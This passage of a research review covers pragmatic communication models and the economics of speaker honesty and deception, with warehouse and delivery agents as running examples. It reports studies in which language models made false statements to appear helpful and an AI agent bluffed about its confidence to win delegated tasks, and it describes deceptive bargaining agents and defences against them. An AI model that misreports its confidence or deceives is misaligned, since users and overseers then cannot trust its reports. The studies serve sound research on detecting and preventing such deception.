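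S₁(u | s) ∝ Truth(u, s) × Informativity(u)^α × exp(−α × C(u))

Truth is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and informativity is one divided by the number of states in which the sentence is true. The factors correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner (roughly, clarity and brevity). α affects how informative and economical the speaker is but not whether it tells the truth, because raising 1 or 0 to a power doesn't change it.

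A speaker who is unsure of the facts can score a sentence by averaging log L₀(s | u) over its own beliefs about s. This makes it extremely cautious, because a sentence that is false in any state the speaker considers possible scores minus infinity, however unlikely that state is. Scontras and colleagues describe an alternative that is easier to compute, in which the speaker draws one state at random from its beliefs and then picks a true and informative sentence about that state. Such a speaker will sometimes assert things it isn't sure of, which violates Grice's demand for adequate evidence. According to Scontras and colleagues, an influential 2013 paper by Goodman and Stuhlmüller stated the cautious formula but plotted predictions from the other version.

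A speaker may also say something false when it has goals other than accuracy. In a model of politeness by Yoon and colleagues, which Scontras and colleagues present, the speaker's utility depends partly on how pleasant the hearer will find their new belief. A speaker who gives this part enough weight will tell a friend that a dull talk was amazing.

### Accuracy or action

Usually a speaker wants the hearer to act on the information. For example, the repair agent has to replace the right part, and the delivery agent has to choose a road. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) asked what changes if the speaker chooses words to influence what the hearer chooses to do.

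The simulated hearer chooses one of three objects, each with a colour and a shape. Each colour and shape has a point value, and an object's reward is the sum of its two values. For example, green is worth 2, blue −2 and circles 1. Only the speaker knows these values. The speaker can send one message about the value of one feature, and the message may be false. The hearer believes it and then chooses according to expected reward, with some randomness.

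The belief-oriented speaker maximises log P(w | u), the log of the hearer's belief in the true set of values w after hearing utterance u. The action-oriented speaker maximises log π(a* | u), where π(a* | u) is the probability that the hearer chooses the best object on offer, a*. Another speaker, which Sumers and colleagues call "combined", maximises the hearer's expected reward over all the objects, Σ π(a | u) × R(a, w), where R(a, w) is the reward for object a. "Reward-oriented" is a better name for this speaker because it has no separate term for truth.

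| Speaker | Share of messages that were true | Hearer's reward on the three objects at hand | Hearer's reward across all possible sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | 100% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action-oriented | 33% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Reward-oriented | 36% | 1.28 | 0.522 |

The action-oriented speaker more than doubles the hearer's reward on the immediate choice, mostly by exaggerating. If a circle is the best object available, the hearer is more likely to choose it when told that circles are worth 2 than when told their true value, 1. But the hearer keeps the inflated belief and makes worse choices when it later chooses among other objects.

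The belief-oriented speaker was a weak comparison, however, because it chose among true messages at random. The hearer began with no opinion about any feature, so every true message was equally informative. The speaker might report the value of blue when none of the available objects was blue. The harm from exaggeration also depends on the softmax. When Sumers and colleagues let the speakers always choose their best message, the action-oriented speaker scored 1.63 on the objects at hand and 0.690 in general. Both scores beat the belief-oriented speaker's, even though more than half of the action-oriented speaker's messages were false. The simulations therefore show that much of what a hearer gains from a tailored falsehood disappears when the situation changes, but not that telling the truth always serves hearers better.

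Truthfulness improved when the speakers considered more of the hearer's possible choices. When the reward-oriented speaker considered all nine objects, it told the truth 53% of the time and the hearer's reward was 0.949 in general. When it always chose its best message, it told the truth every time, saying that green is worth 2, and the reward rose to 1.28. The action-oriented speaker still focused only on the single best object, so it had no preference between saying that green was worth 2, which is true, and saying that circles were, which is false. These hearers believed every message, and each speaker sent only one, so no hearer could catch a speaker exaggerating and stop listening.

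### Giving truthfulness its own weight

If truth is only a means to good choices, the speaker will drop it whenever a falsehood works better. Later work therefore gave truthfulness a weight of its own. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, combined it with relevance, which they define by how much an utterance improves the hearer's decisions. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, use the same scheme with different names:

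U = λ × U_helpfulness + (1 − λ) × U_honesty

Helpfulness is the hearer's expected reward, as it was for the reward-oriented speaker. Honesty is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The weight λ ranges from 0 (only honesty counts) to 1 (only helpfulness counts).

In both studies the speaker is a guide advising a tourist who must choose one of three mushrooms. The best of the three has spots, which are worth 1. Saying "Spots are worth 1" is true and helpful. Saying "Spots are worth 2" is false but more persuasive. Saying "Green is worth 2" is true but useless, because none of the three mushrooms is green.

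Under this formula, a false sentence scores two points lower on honesty than a true one, so its total score is higher only if it improves the hearer's expected reward by more than 2(1 − λ)/λ. This threshold is about 1.6 points at λ = 0.55 and about 0.2 at λ = 0.9.

The 2023 experiments found that people trade off truthfulness and relevance by degrees and do not put either strictly first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, which restates the model as computer code, lists the values of λ that best fitted their choices. Without any push towards truth or relevance, λ was 0.55 when people composed their own message from 30 options and 0.75 when they decided whether to endorse a particular message. In conditions that encouraged truthfulness, these values fell to 0.35 and 0.15, so λ depends on the setting and is not a fixed trait.

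Liu and colleagues also fitted λ to seven language models. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the weight on helpfulness, with very strong evidence for this in four of the seven, and most of the models then made more false statements. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful and were also generally helpful, so the task did not require trading one for the other.

The honesty term scores whether a sentence is true, so it does not penalize a true sentence that gives the hearer a false belief. The warehouse agent's misleading truth about the trucks on River Road would get the highest honesty score. The original RSA speaker scores a sentence by how strongly the hearer will believe the true state, so it would score this one poorly, provided its hearer model could predict the false belief.

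### What the basic model takes for granted

The modeller has to list the sentences the speaker could have used, and the predictions depend heavily on that list. If the maintenance agent could also say "A has failed", then at α = 1 it would do so 57% of the time, and the share for "not C" would drop from 67% to 29%. Scontras and colleagues report no settled method for choosing the alternatives. There is also no independent way to set α, and researchers usually fit it to the data. In *What Do You Think I Thought You'd Think?*, Tyulina (2025) counts constructing the alternatives among the main obstacles to using RSA in conversational software, along with deciding how many layers to compute and tracking users' changing goals and moods.

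*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) used language models both to propose alternatives and to evaluate them. The models were good at proposing alternatives and at evaluations that called for an intuitive judgement, but worse at evaluations that called for a theoretical measure. *CRAFT* (2026) divides the task similarly, making the probability of a sentence proportional to S_base(u | z) × L(z | u). The first factor is how likely a language model is to produce sentence u given the intended meaning z, and the second is how likely a hearer model is to recover z from u. A fluent sentence that the hearer would misunderstand therefore gets a low score.

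The speaker also needs to know the hearer's prior beliefs, which were given in the conveyor example. It can estimate them by watching what the hearer does. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, modelled observers who watch a player search for keys in a maze. A player who needs a blue key and walks straight past a box probably doesn't believe that the box contains one. The model considers many combinations of goals and beliefs, and gives more weight to those under which the player's moves make sense. Its estimates of the player's beliefs correlated at 0.92 with the ratings of 100 people. A warehouse agent could likewise treat a truck's turn towards River Road as evidence that the delivery agent thinks the road is open. However, the player in the maze study always knew where everything was, so the study did not test the method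 on players with false beliefs.

When the speaker has good information about the hearer's priors, the benefit can be large. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor readings from four simulated drones and click on any that became critical. A briefing before each scene warned them of either most of the coming problems or only a few. Some participants heard alerts from an RSA-based planner that took their knowledge into account. The planner might shorten an alert to "battery low" for someone who already expected trouble with drone 3, and use the time saved to announce a problem that the briefing had left out. The others heard full descriptions of the problems, in order, until the speaking time ran out.

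People with the planner caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for the others. Almost all of the gain went to people with sparse briefings, who caught 86.0% with the planner and 74.5% without it. The earlier theory had predicted the largest gain for well-briefed listeners, because they could fill in the most for themselves. People's beliefs after each scene were no more accurate overall than the other group's, even though the planner chose its alerts to make beliefs about critical readings more accurate. Das and colleagues could not tell whether people never formed the fuller understanding or had forgotten it by the time they answered. The planner also differed from the comparison system in which problems it announced and when, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of shorter alerts.

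In the basic model, the speaker is also fully informed, and a pragmatic listener relies on this. If someone who has seen the whole pizza box says that John ate some of the pizza, the hearer can infer that he didn't eat all of it. If the speaker saw only a plate with crumbs on it, they may have said "some" because they didn't know whether he ate it all. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's version therefore lets the hearer take into account what the speaker has observed. Similarly, the warehouse agent's silence about Hill Road suggests an open road only to a delivery agent that thinks the warehouse agent has checked.

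The basic model assumes that the speaker is cooperative. Researchers can change this assumption by rewriting the speaker's utility or adding rules about what it may say, as *Assertion and Belief* (2026) does in a study of sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it". A hearer who suspects that the speaker has an agenda will then interpret the same words differently. For example, in a model that Hawkins (2021) helped develop, a hearer who expects a persuasive speaker to lead with its best evidence can take a weak argument for a claim as a reason to doubt the claim.

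## Models of the speaker's reliability and incentives

A hearer who suspects that the speaker has an agenda must decide how far to trust what the speaker says, and a speaker who wants to be believed must predict that decision. Some computer scientists treat the speaker's reliability as another unknown for the hearer to estimate. Economists usually start from the speaker's interests and work out how much a hearer who knows those interests can learn from the speaker.

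### What a message reveals about the world and the speaker

Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, built a planning model on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of an agent that cannot see the true state of its surroundings. The agent gives each possible state a probability, revises these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions for their long-run reward. In an interactive POMDP, the agent is also uncertain about other agents, including what they believe, what they want and how good their sensors are. Gmytrasiewicz's communicative version adds messages, treating sending a message as an action and receiving one as an observation.

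Suppose that your friend Joe tells you in Palo Alto that it is 45 degrees Fahrenheit outside. His weather app may be set to Chicago, which would be a failure of competence, or he may be playing a prank, which would be a failure of sincerity. In simplified form, the hearer's update covers both:

p(s, θ′ | m) ∝ p(m | θ′) × p(θ′ | o, θ) × p(o | s, θ) × p(s, θ)

The last factor is the hearer's prior belief about the state s and the speaker θ. Competence is p(o | s, θ), the probability that the speaker observes o when the state is s. The factor p(θ′ | o, θ) describes how that observation changes the speaker's beliefs, which are part of θ′. Sincerity is p(m | θ′), the probability that a speaker with those beliefs sends message m. The hearer doesn't know what the speaker observed, so it sums over every possible observation.

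The warehouse agent's report about River Road can serve as an example. The delivery agent gives the closure a probability of 0.2. It thinks that the warehouse agent's road information is right 90% of the time, and that the warehouse agent is 80% likely to be sincere and otherwise says the opposite of what it believes. The warehouse agent says "River Road is closed", which could have come about in four ways:

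| River Road | Warehouse agent | Its information | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | sincere | right | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144 |
| closed | insincere | wrong | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 |
| open | sincere | wrong | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064 |
| open | insincere | right | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144 |

These add up to 0.356. The road is closed in the top two rows, so the delivery agent's belief in the closure rises to 0.148 / 0.356, or 0.42. It would have risen to 0.69 if the delivery agent had been certain of the warehouse agent's sincerity, but an honest report of a real closure and a lie about an open road are now equally probable.

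The message also lowers the delivery agent's belief that the warehouse agent is sincere, from 0.8 to 0.58 (0.208 / 0.356). The road is usually open, so an insincere agent, which reports the opposite of what it believes, would say "closed" 74% of the time, and a sincere one only 26% of the time. If the delivery agent then sees the barrier, this belief rises to 0.97, because an insincere agent would report a real closure only if it had misread the road. If it instead finds the road open, the belief falls to 0.31.

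A hearer that tracked only the share of the speaker's reports that were true, here 74%, would also have given the closure a probability of 0.42, but it would have had no separate estimate of the speaker's sincerity.

### The honest speaker with surprising news

An honest speaker who says something unexpected therefore loses credibility, at least until somebody verifies it. Suppose the warehouse agent next reports another event that the delivery agent thought only 20% likely. This second report raises the delivery agent's belief in that event to only 0.25 if nobody has verified the closure, but to 0.64 if somebody has. In the unverified case, the delivery agent's belief in the warehouse agent's sincerity also falls again, to 0.33.

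Expected news has the opposite effect. If the warehouse agent had said that River Road was open, as the delivery agent already thought, the delivery agent's belief in its sincerity would have risen from 0.8 to 0.92 without any check of the claim. People seem to reason similarly. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people spontaneously revise their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim is.

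A speaker that can predict this discount can plan around it. If the delivery agent changes its route only when it thinks a closure is more likely than not, the bare statement will fail, because it leaves belief in the closure at 0.42. The warehouse agent should therefore attach the county notice. It could also ask a second agent to report. If that agent has the same record and independent information, its agreement raises the belief to 0.67. Or the warehouse agent could begin with something the delivery agent expects to hear. If that brings the delivery agent's estimate of its sincerity to 0.92, the closure report alone would raise the belief to 0.56.

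Dishonest speakers can use the last of these tactics too. The calculation assumed that an insincere agent always says the opposite of what it believes, but a liar would tell the truth when that served it better. In Gmytrasiewicz's model, the hearer therefore works out how well each message would serve a speaker with given beliefs and goals, and predicts the speaker's choice with RSA's softmax rule. The rate of sincerity is then not fixed but depends on how well sincerity serves the speaker's goals.

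### Planning what to say

The speaker chooses a message and a physical action together, to maximise the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the beliefs that both agents will hold afterwards. Messages have no direct effect on the physical world in this model, so their value comes from producing beliefs that lead the agents to act better, or to act as the speaker wants. Joe may enjoy tricking you into dressing for winter on a mild day, but if he plans further ahead, he will also consider that you might retaliate and refuse to believe him again. If you won't have a chance to retaliate, you may want to check the temperature yourself.

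To predict a self-interested speaker, the hearer has to consider what the speaker expects the hearer to do, which depends in turn on what the speaker thinks the hearer expects, and this reasoning could go on forever. Gmytrasiewicz limits it by giving each agent a level. A level-0 agent has a "flat" POMDP, with beliefs about the world and no model of other agents. A level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, and a level-2 agent can also have beliefs about level-1 agents. If beliefs about the world count as first-order, an agent's highest order of belief is one more than its level.

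A level-0 hearer cannot use the update above, because it has no model of a speaker to explain the message. Gmytrasiewicz suggests that it mix the message into its beliefs literally:

new belief = (1 − β) × old belief + β × message

The weight β can grow if relying on messages has helped in the past. The paper acknowledges that this rule isn't Bayesian. In *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023) later proposed a Bayesian way for the bottom agent to learn from messages.

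The paper demonstrates the model with a game in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. An agent can open a door or listen for a growl, which seems to come from the correct side 60% of the time. Each agent gains 20 if they both open the door with the gold, loses 50 if they both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. An agent that listens alone and hears every growl from the left becomes 60% sure that the tiger is there, then 69%, then 77%. It needs seven growls, and eight time steps, to reach 94%. If the agents also tell each other their beliefs, and these agree, an agent can reach 94% at the fifth step and open the other door.

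Gmytrasiewicz's agent gets this benefit by inferring what the other agent heard instead of taking its messages literally. After two growls, it is 69% sure that the tiger is on the left, and then the other agent reports a probability of 0.6. It infers that the other agent must have heard a growl from the left too, so its own belief rises to 77%, whereas averaging the two numbers would have made it less sure. The other agent's next message, "0.77", is based partly on what the first agent had told it. The first agent has kept track of this, so it counts only the new growl.

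In this game, both agents know that they want the same thing, so neither has a reason to lie. An agent that suspected its partner had different payoffs would have to consider that the partner had heard the growl on the right and said "0.6" to lure it to the wrong door. Gmytrasiewicz describes this case but leaves the calculation to later work. The example therefore shows what a hearer gains by modelling an honest speaker's beliefs, but not how well the same update would detect a dishonest one. *Telling Friend from Foe* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2021) returns to sincerity and deception.

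Modelling more levels also takes more computation. An agent that considers up to M models of the other agent at each of l levels has to solve about M^l single-agent planning problems, which is a thousand for ten models and three levels. No agent can model another as reasoning more deeply than itself, so a speaker that reasons more deeply than its hearer can take advantage of this.

### How much a biased speaker can say

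*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a hearer can learn from a speaker when it knows exactly what the speaker wants. The paper studies cheap talk, meaning messages that don't themselves affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In effect, the speaker divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple version of this theory as a benchmark for language models that play the speaker.

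Suppose the warehouse agent knows what share ω of a truck its goods will fill, and the delivery agent must choose what share a to reserve. All values of ω from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The delivery agent wants to reserve exactly ω, so its loss is (a − ω)². The warehouse agent wants some slack, so its ideal reservation is ω + b and its loss is (a − ω − b)². Both agents know the bias b, which is 0.12 here.

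The two agents cannot settle on exact reports. If the delivery agent believes the warehouse agent's number, the warehouse agent will add 0.12 to the true value. If the delivery agent learns to subtract 0.12, the warehouse agent will add 0.24, and so on.

A vaguer report can do better, but dividing the range in half doesn't work either. The delivery agent would reserve 0.25 of the truck if it heard "less than half" and 0.75 if it heard "more than half". A warehouse agent with goods for 0.45 of the truck wants 0.57 reserved, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "more than half". It would say this whenever its goods filled more than 0.38 of the truck.

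For a division to be stable, a warehouse agent exactly on a boundary must have no preference between the two neighbouring messages. Let the boundaries be t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. On hearing an interval, the delivery agent reserves its midpoint. At boundary tⱼ, the warehouse agent's ideal must therefore lie halfway between the two neighbouring midpoints:

1. tⱼ + b = ½ × [(tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2 + (tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/2]
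2. Multiplying by four gives 4tⱼ + 4b = tⱼ₋₁ + 2tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁.
3. Rearranging gives tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. With b = 0.12 and two intervals, 2ℓ + 0.48 = 1, so ℓ = 0.26. With three intervals, 3ℓ + 1.44 = 1, which would make ℓ negative. The delivery agent can therefore learn at most whether the goods will fill less or more than 26% of the truck, and it reserves 13% if less and 63% if more. A warehouse agent with goods for exactly 26% wants 38%, which is equally far from 13% and 63%.

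A smaller bias allows more detailed messages. The maximum is seven intervals at b = 0.01, four at 0.04 and three at 0.08. From b = 0.25 upwards, the delivery agent can learn nothing. Even with a small bias, there is always also an equilibrium in which the speaker's messages carry no information and the hearer ignores them, so the theory sets an upper limit on communication but does not guarantee any.

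This also hurts the speaker. At b = 0.12, the delivery agent's average loss is 0.035 with two intervals, compared with 0.083 with no information. The warehouse agent's average loss is 0.050, but it would be 0.014 if the delivery agent always knew the true amount. Before it knows how much it has to ship, the warehouse agent would therefore benefit from installing a scale that both agents can read.

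In the two-interval equilibrium, the warehouse agent can word its message truthfully. The conflict of interest leaves the delivery agent with less detail but no false belief. This depends on the delivery agent knowing the size of the bias, b. If it wrongly thought that b was zero, it would accept an exact figure as true and reserve too much.

### Reputation

Hearers are often unsure of a speaker's motives and learn about them over time, a situation that *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models. In these models, a speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, so even a speaker with bad motives has a reason to tell the truth for a while. That speaker may later benefit from using its reputation to deceive the hearer. Sobel argues that reputation can sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts, but his theory also describes when those arrangements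 end in betrayal.

A speaker's record of true reports is weak evidence of honesty when dishonest speakers also have good reason to tell the truth. In the road example, the delivery agent was initially 80% sure that the warehouse agent was sincere. Verifying the closure raised this to 97%, on the assumption that an insincere agent always reports the opposite of what it believes. If an insincere agent would tell the truth half the time to build credit, the figure would rise only to 88%. If it would always tell the truth at this stage, the figure would stay at 80%.

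Concern for reputation can also make a speaker less informative. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) cite earlier models in which the wish to appear well informed impedes communication. A speaker who would lose trust by reporting something surprising has a motive to withhold it.

### Confidence reports that win work

Arghal and colleagues model an AI agent that reports how confident it is about a task before a user decides whether to delegate it. The user pays the agent for each delegated task, whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent may be honest or strategic, and its ability may be high or low. It always knows its true chance of success, so any false report results from its incentives. The user has to judge honesty and ability together, and sees how the agent performs only after delegating.

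Suppose success is worth 10 to the user. Doing the task personally always succeeds but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 4, while the agent charges a fee of 1. The user should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. A high-ability agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a low-ability agent 40%. The user initially believes the agent is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and equally likely to have high or low ability.

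An honest agent reports high confidence only on easy tasks. If strategic agents report high confidence on every task, a high report still implies a 75% chance of success, so the user delegates despite expecting some bluffs. If the user thought only 20% of agents were honest, the implied chance would fall to 69%, and the user would refuse every agent, including the honest ones.

One round can move the user's two beliefs in opposite directions. These are the user's new beliefs if strategic agents always report high confidence:

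| What the user sees | Belief that the agent is honest | Belief that its ability is high |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first task | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High report, then success | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| High report, then failure | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Low report, no delegation | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A low report convinces the user that the agent is honest, but also suggests that it finds many tasks hard. Even when the agent succeeds, a high report slightly reduces the user's belief in its honesty, because strategic agents send more high reports than honest ones do.

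Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents will not all report honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected them to, the user would take every high report to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck. Bluffing would then not harm an agent's reputation for honesty, so each strategic agent would have a reason to bluff.

How much an agent bluffs depends on its reputation and its patience. With the numbers above, the user will delegate again after a success but not after a failure. An agent that bluffs on a hard task gains today's fee but has a 70% chance of losing tomorrow's. It bluffs every time if it values today's fee more than 70% of tomorrow's. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, but it never stops completely, because if it did, the user would forgive every failure.

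More trust makes bluffing worse. If the user began 90% sure that the agent was honest, they would keep delegating after a single failure, so a strategic agent would bluff on every hard task, however patient it was. The opposite distortion, reporting low confidence on an easy task, can occur only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. Otherwise there are too many honest agents for a low report to look like good news.

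Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. Where the theory predicts a bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time. The model estimated a probability of about 0.68 that users would accept a high report, though they were certain to. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. These errors in its beliefs about the hearer made it more honest. With a better hearer model and the same goals, it would probably have bluffed more.

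The effect persisted on multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy. When asked directly, it was 28.5 percentage points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this gap fell to 13.9 points in the game. When it reported confidence of 90% or more, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% within it.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that, given the behaviour measured in the first experiment, users who took reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could gain from delegating to honest agents. Suspicious users would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest. The users in both the theory and the calculation were ideal Bayesian reasoners or simple rules, so these figures do not measure how real people would respond.

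The result depends heavily on how the agent earns its fee. A proper scoring rule can induce forecasters to report truthfully by rewarding them according to how well their stated probabilities match the outcomes. But if a user never delegates a task, there is no outcome to score. Arghal and colleagues note that some guarantees of truthful reporting fail when the forecast affects whether anyone attempts the task, or when the forecaster has a stake in the decision.

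### When one side reasons more deeply

The user in the Confidence Game knows that strategic agents exist. A hearer whose model doesn't include the kind of speaker it faces is worse off than that user. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019), in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*, suggested that agents can protect themselves from lies by modelling more levels of nested beliefs than the liar does or by planning further ahead. However, the liar may reason more deeply than the hearer.

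Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated this with a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. The agents exchange no words, so the receiver has to judge the sender by its offers.

The receiver knows of two kinds of sender. A selfish sender starts with an offer close to zero and raises it after a refusal, so the receiver does best to refuse low offers until they improve. The other kind makes offers at random, so refusing achieves nothing and the receiver accepts whatever it gets.

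A sender that models the receiver's beliefs can deceive the receiver by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple selfish sender would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low offers are not evidence against the sender being random. The receiver therefore keeps believing that the sender is random and keeps accepting. On average, the deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

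The sender needed only second-order beliefs to do this. More evidence would not have helped the receiver, because Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the types of sender that the receiver already considers possible, and these did not include a selfish sender posing as a random one.

Alon and colleagues define deception as requiring the deceiver to reason more deeply than its victim. This seems too narrow, because the delivery agent in the road example knew that the warehouse agent might be lying, and a lie would still have doubled the delivery agent's estimate of the probability of a closure that didn't exist.

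### Noticing that something is wrong

Alon and colleagues' defence lets the receiver detect that its model has failed without having to work out why. After each offer, the receiver runs two checks on every type of sender it knows:

- **Is this behaviour typical of that type?** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from the type and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. It then compares the results with the compressed sequence of real offers. A long run of identical low offers, for example, compresses too well to look random.
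- **Is the receiver earning what it should?** The receiver compares its total reward so far with the range it would expect against that type.

If a sender type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the receiver concludes that the sender is outside its model and stops trying to predict it. In the bargaining game, the receiver then refuses every further offer. This hurts both sides, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the refusals and has a reason to avoid them. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the receiver instead chooses the action with the least bad worst case.

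In the bargaining game, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and make some generous enough to pass the checks. When the sender was willing to keep as little as 10% of the money, the best settings doubled the receiver's average reward from the 0.1 it earned when exploited. If the sender insisted on keeping at least half, most settings left the receiver with less than 0.1, although they also cut the sender's earnings.

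The main weakness of the checks is false alarms. The receiver should have earned about 0.5 per round against a sender that really was random, but it earned only about 0.4 even with the most lenient settings. With the strictest settings, it almost always ended up refusing an innocent partner. The checks detect any departure from what the receiver expects, dishonest or not, so even a partner that is more generous than expected can set them off. An honest speaker with surprising news would face the same problem as with the trust update, but the penalty would be harsher because the receiver's refusal is permanent.

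Deeper reasoning has a similar drawback. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes a buyer who pretends to want the item it likes less, to mislead a seller. A seller that recognises the deception stops learning from the buyer's behaviour, so it also ignores any true information the behaviour would have revealed. In related simulations, agents with deeper models were better at resisting manipulation, but they also saw intentions in behaviour that was random or harmless.

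## Experiments on human speakers and hearers

The models described so far assume that speakers and hearers can carry out all the necessary calculations. People often lack the time or memory for this, and psychologists have long disagreed about how much people use a model of the other person when they talk. Experiments on people give a fairer standard for dialogue agents than an ideal reasoner does, since an agent that ignores its hearer may do no worse than a person who is short of time.

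### Objects that only one person can see

Many of these experiments give two people different views of the same objects. In *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, Keysar and Horton (1996) had speakers describe a shape that was near a smaller one of the same kind, such as a large triangle near a small triangle. If the hearer could see both, "the big triangle" was a helpful description. If only the speaker could see the smaller one, "big" was unnecessary and hinted at an object that the hearer didn't know about. According to the University of Edinburgh's web pages on pragmatics, speakers with unlimited time said "big" only when the hearer could see both triangles. Under time pressure, the hearer's view did not affect their wording. Keysar and Horton concluded that speakers first plan an utterance without considering the common ground and then check it against the common ground.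 On this account, time pressure cuts the check short.

Even with plenty of time, speakers do not always adapt to the hearer's perspective. In *Stick or Switch*, people described ambiguous shapes, one of which looked like a nun to some and like Darth Vader to others. They had no deadline and could read how the hearer had described the same shape. When the two descriptions differed, speakers switched to the hearer's on 43% of trials, but on 38% they kept their own or only added to it. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* reports that drawing speakers' attention to the hearer's perspective didn't stop them from leaking private information, even in an easy task. Wardlow Lane and Liersch (2012) found that when they offered speakers points or cash for keeping a hidden object secret, speakers became more likely to give it away with a word like "big".

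Hearers make similar mistakes. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated 20 people opposite a "director" who told them how to move objects around a set of 16 slots. Some slots had backs that hid their contents from the director. In one arrangement the hearer could see three candles, but the smallest was hidden from the director, so "the small candle" had to mean the smaller of the other two. Hearers reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials and moved it in 17%. They never reached into that slot when it held something that didn't fit the description. Another 40 participants had helped to hide the objects, and they still reached for the wrong one 20% of the time.

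In other eye-tracking studies, hearers used the speaker's perspective much earlier. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* summarises work by Heller and colleagues in which hearers told to "pick up the big…" ignored a big box if they knew the speaker couldn't see the smaller box beside it. A speaker who saw only one box would have had no reason to call it big.

### When speakers do adapt

Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, had 20 speakers watch a Road Runner cartoon and tell its story three times, twice to one hearer and once to another. Speakers mentioned fewer events and used fewer words when retelling the story to the same hearer than when telling it to a new one. If they had shortened it only because they were used to telling it, the new hearer would have got the short version too. Speakers also pronounced identical phrases more clearly for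 the new hearer. Galati and Brennan point out that these adjustments require only a "one-bit" hearer model, which records whether the hearer has heard the story before.

Speakers can also allow for objects they cannot see. In *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018), 83 pairs played an online game in which the speaker typed a description of one object in a grid. In half the trials, curtains hid one or two of the other objects from the speaker but not from the hearer. When the target was the only star the speaker could see, "star" was enough to distinguish it from the other visible objects. Speakers still used 1.25 more words on average when there were curtains than when there were none, mostly to mention the star's colour and texture in case another star was hidden. They added 0.56 words when there were no curtains but a similar object was in plain view.

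These speakers differed from Keysar and Horton's mainly in how much work the hearer model required and whether they had time to do it. A storyteller knows before starting whether the hearer has heard the story. A curtain is a visible reminder that the hearer can see more, and speakers could respond by adding detail without working out what was behind it. Keysar and Horton's speakers had to leave out a word that described what was in front of them, and under time pressure they had little chance to notice the word before saying it.

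Memory affects how much speakers adapt to what a hearer knows. In Horton and Gerrig (2005), *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*, speakers described picture cards to two partners in turn. Some described different categories to each partner, such as birds and dogs to one and fish and frogs to the other. Others described two cards from every category to each partner, so they had to remember which partner had seen which card. When each partner later received the full set, the first group adapted their descriptions more to what that partner had already seen.

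### Sharing the work

A speaker's effort can also depend on how much effort the hearer is likely to make. If the hearer could be relied on to ignore everything hidden from the speaker, the speaker could just say "star". Hawkins and colleagues added this idea to RSA. Each person gives the other's perspective a weight w, from 0 (only my own view counts) to 1 (the other's view counts fully), and chooses the weight that maximises

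U(w) = expected accuracy − β × w

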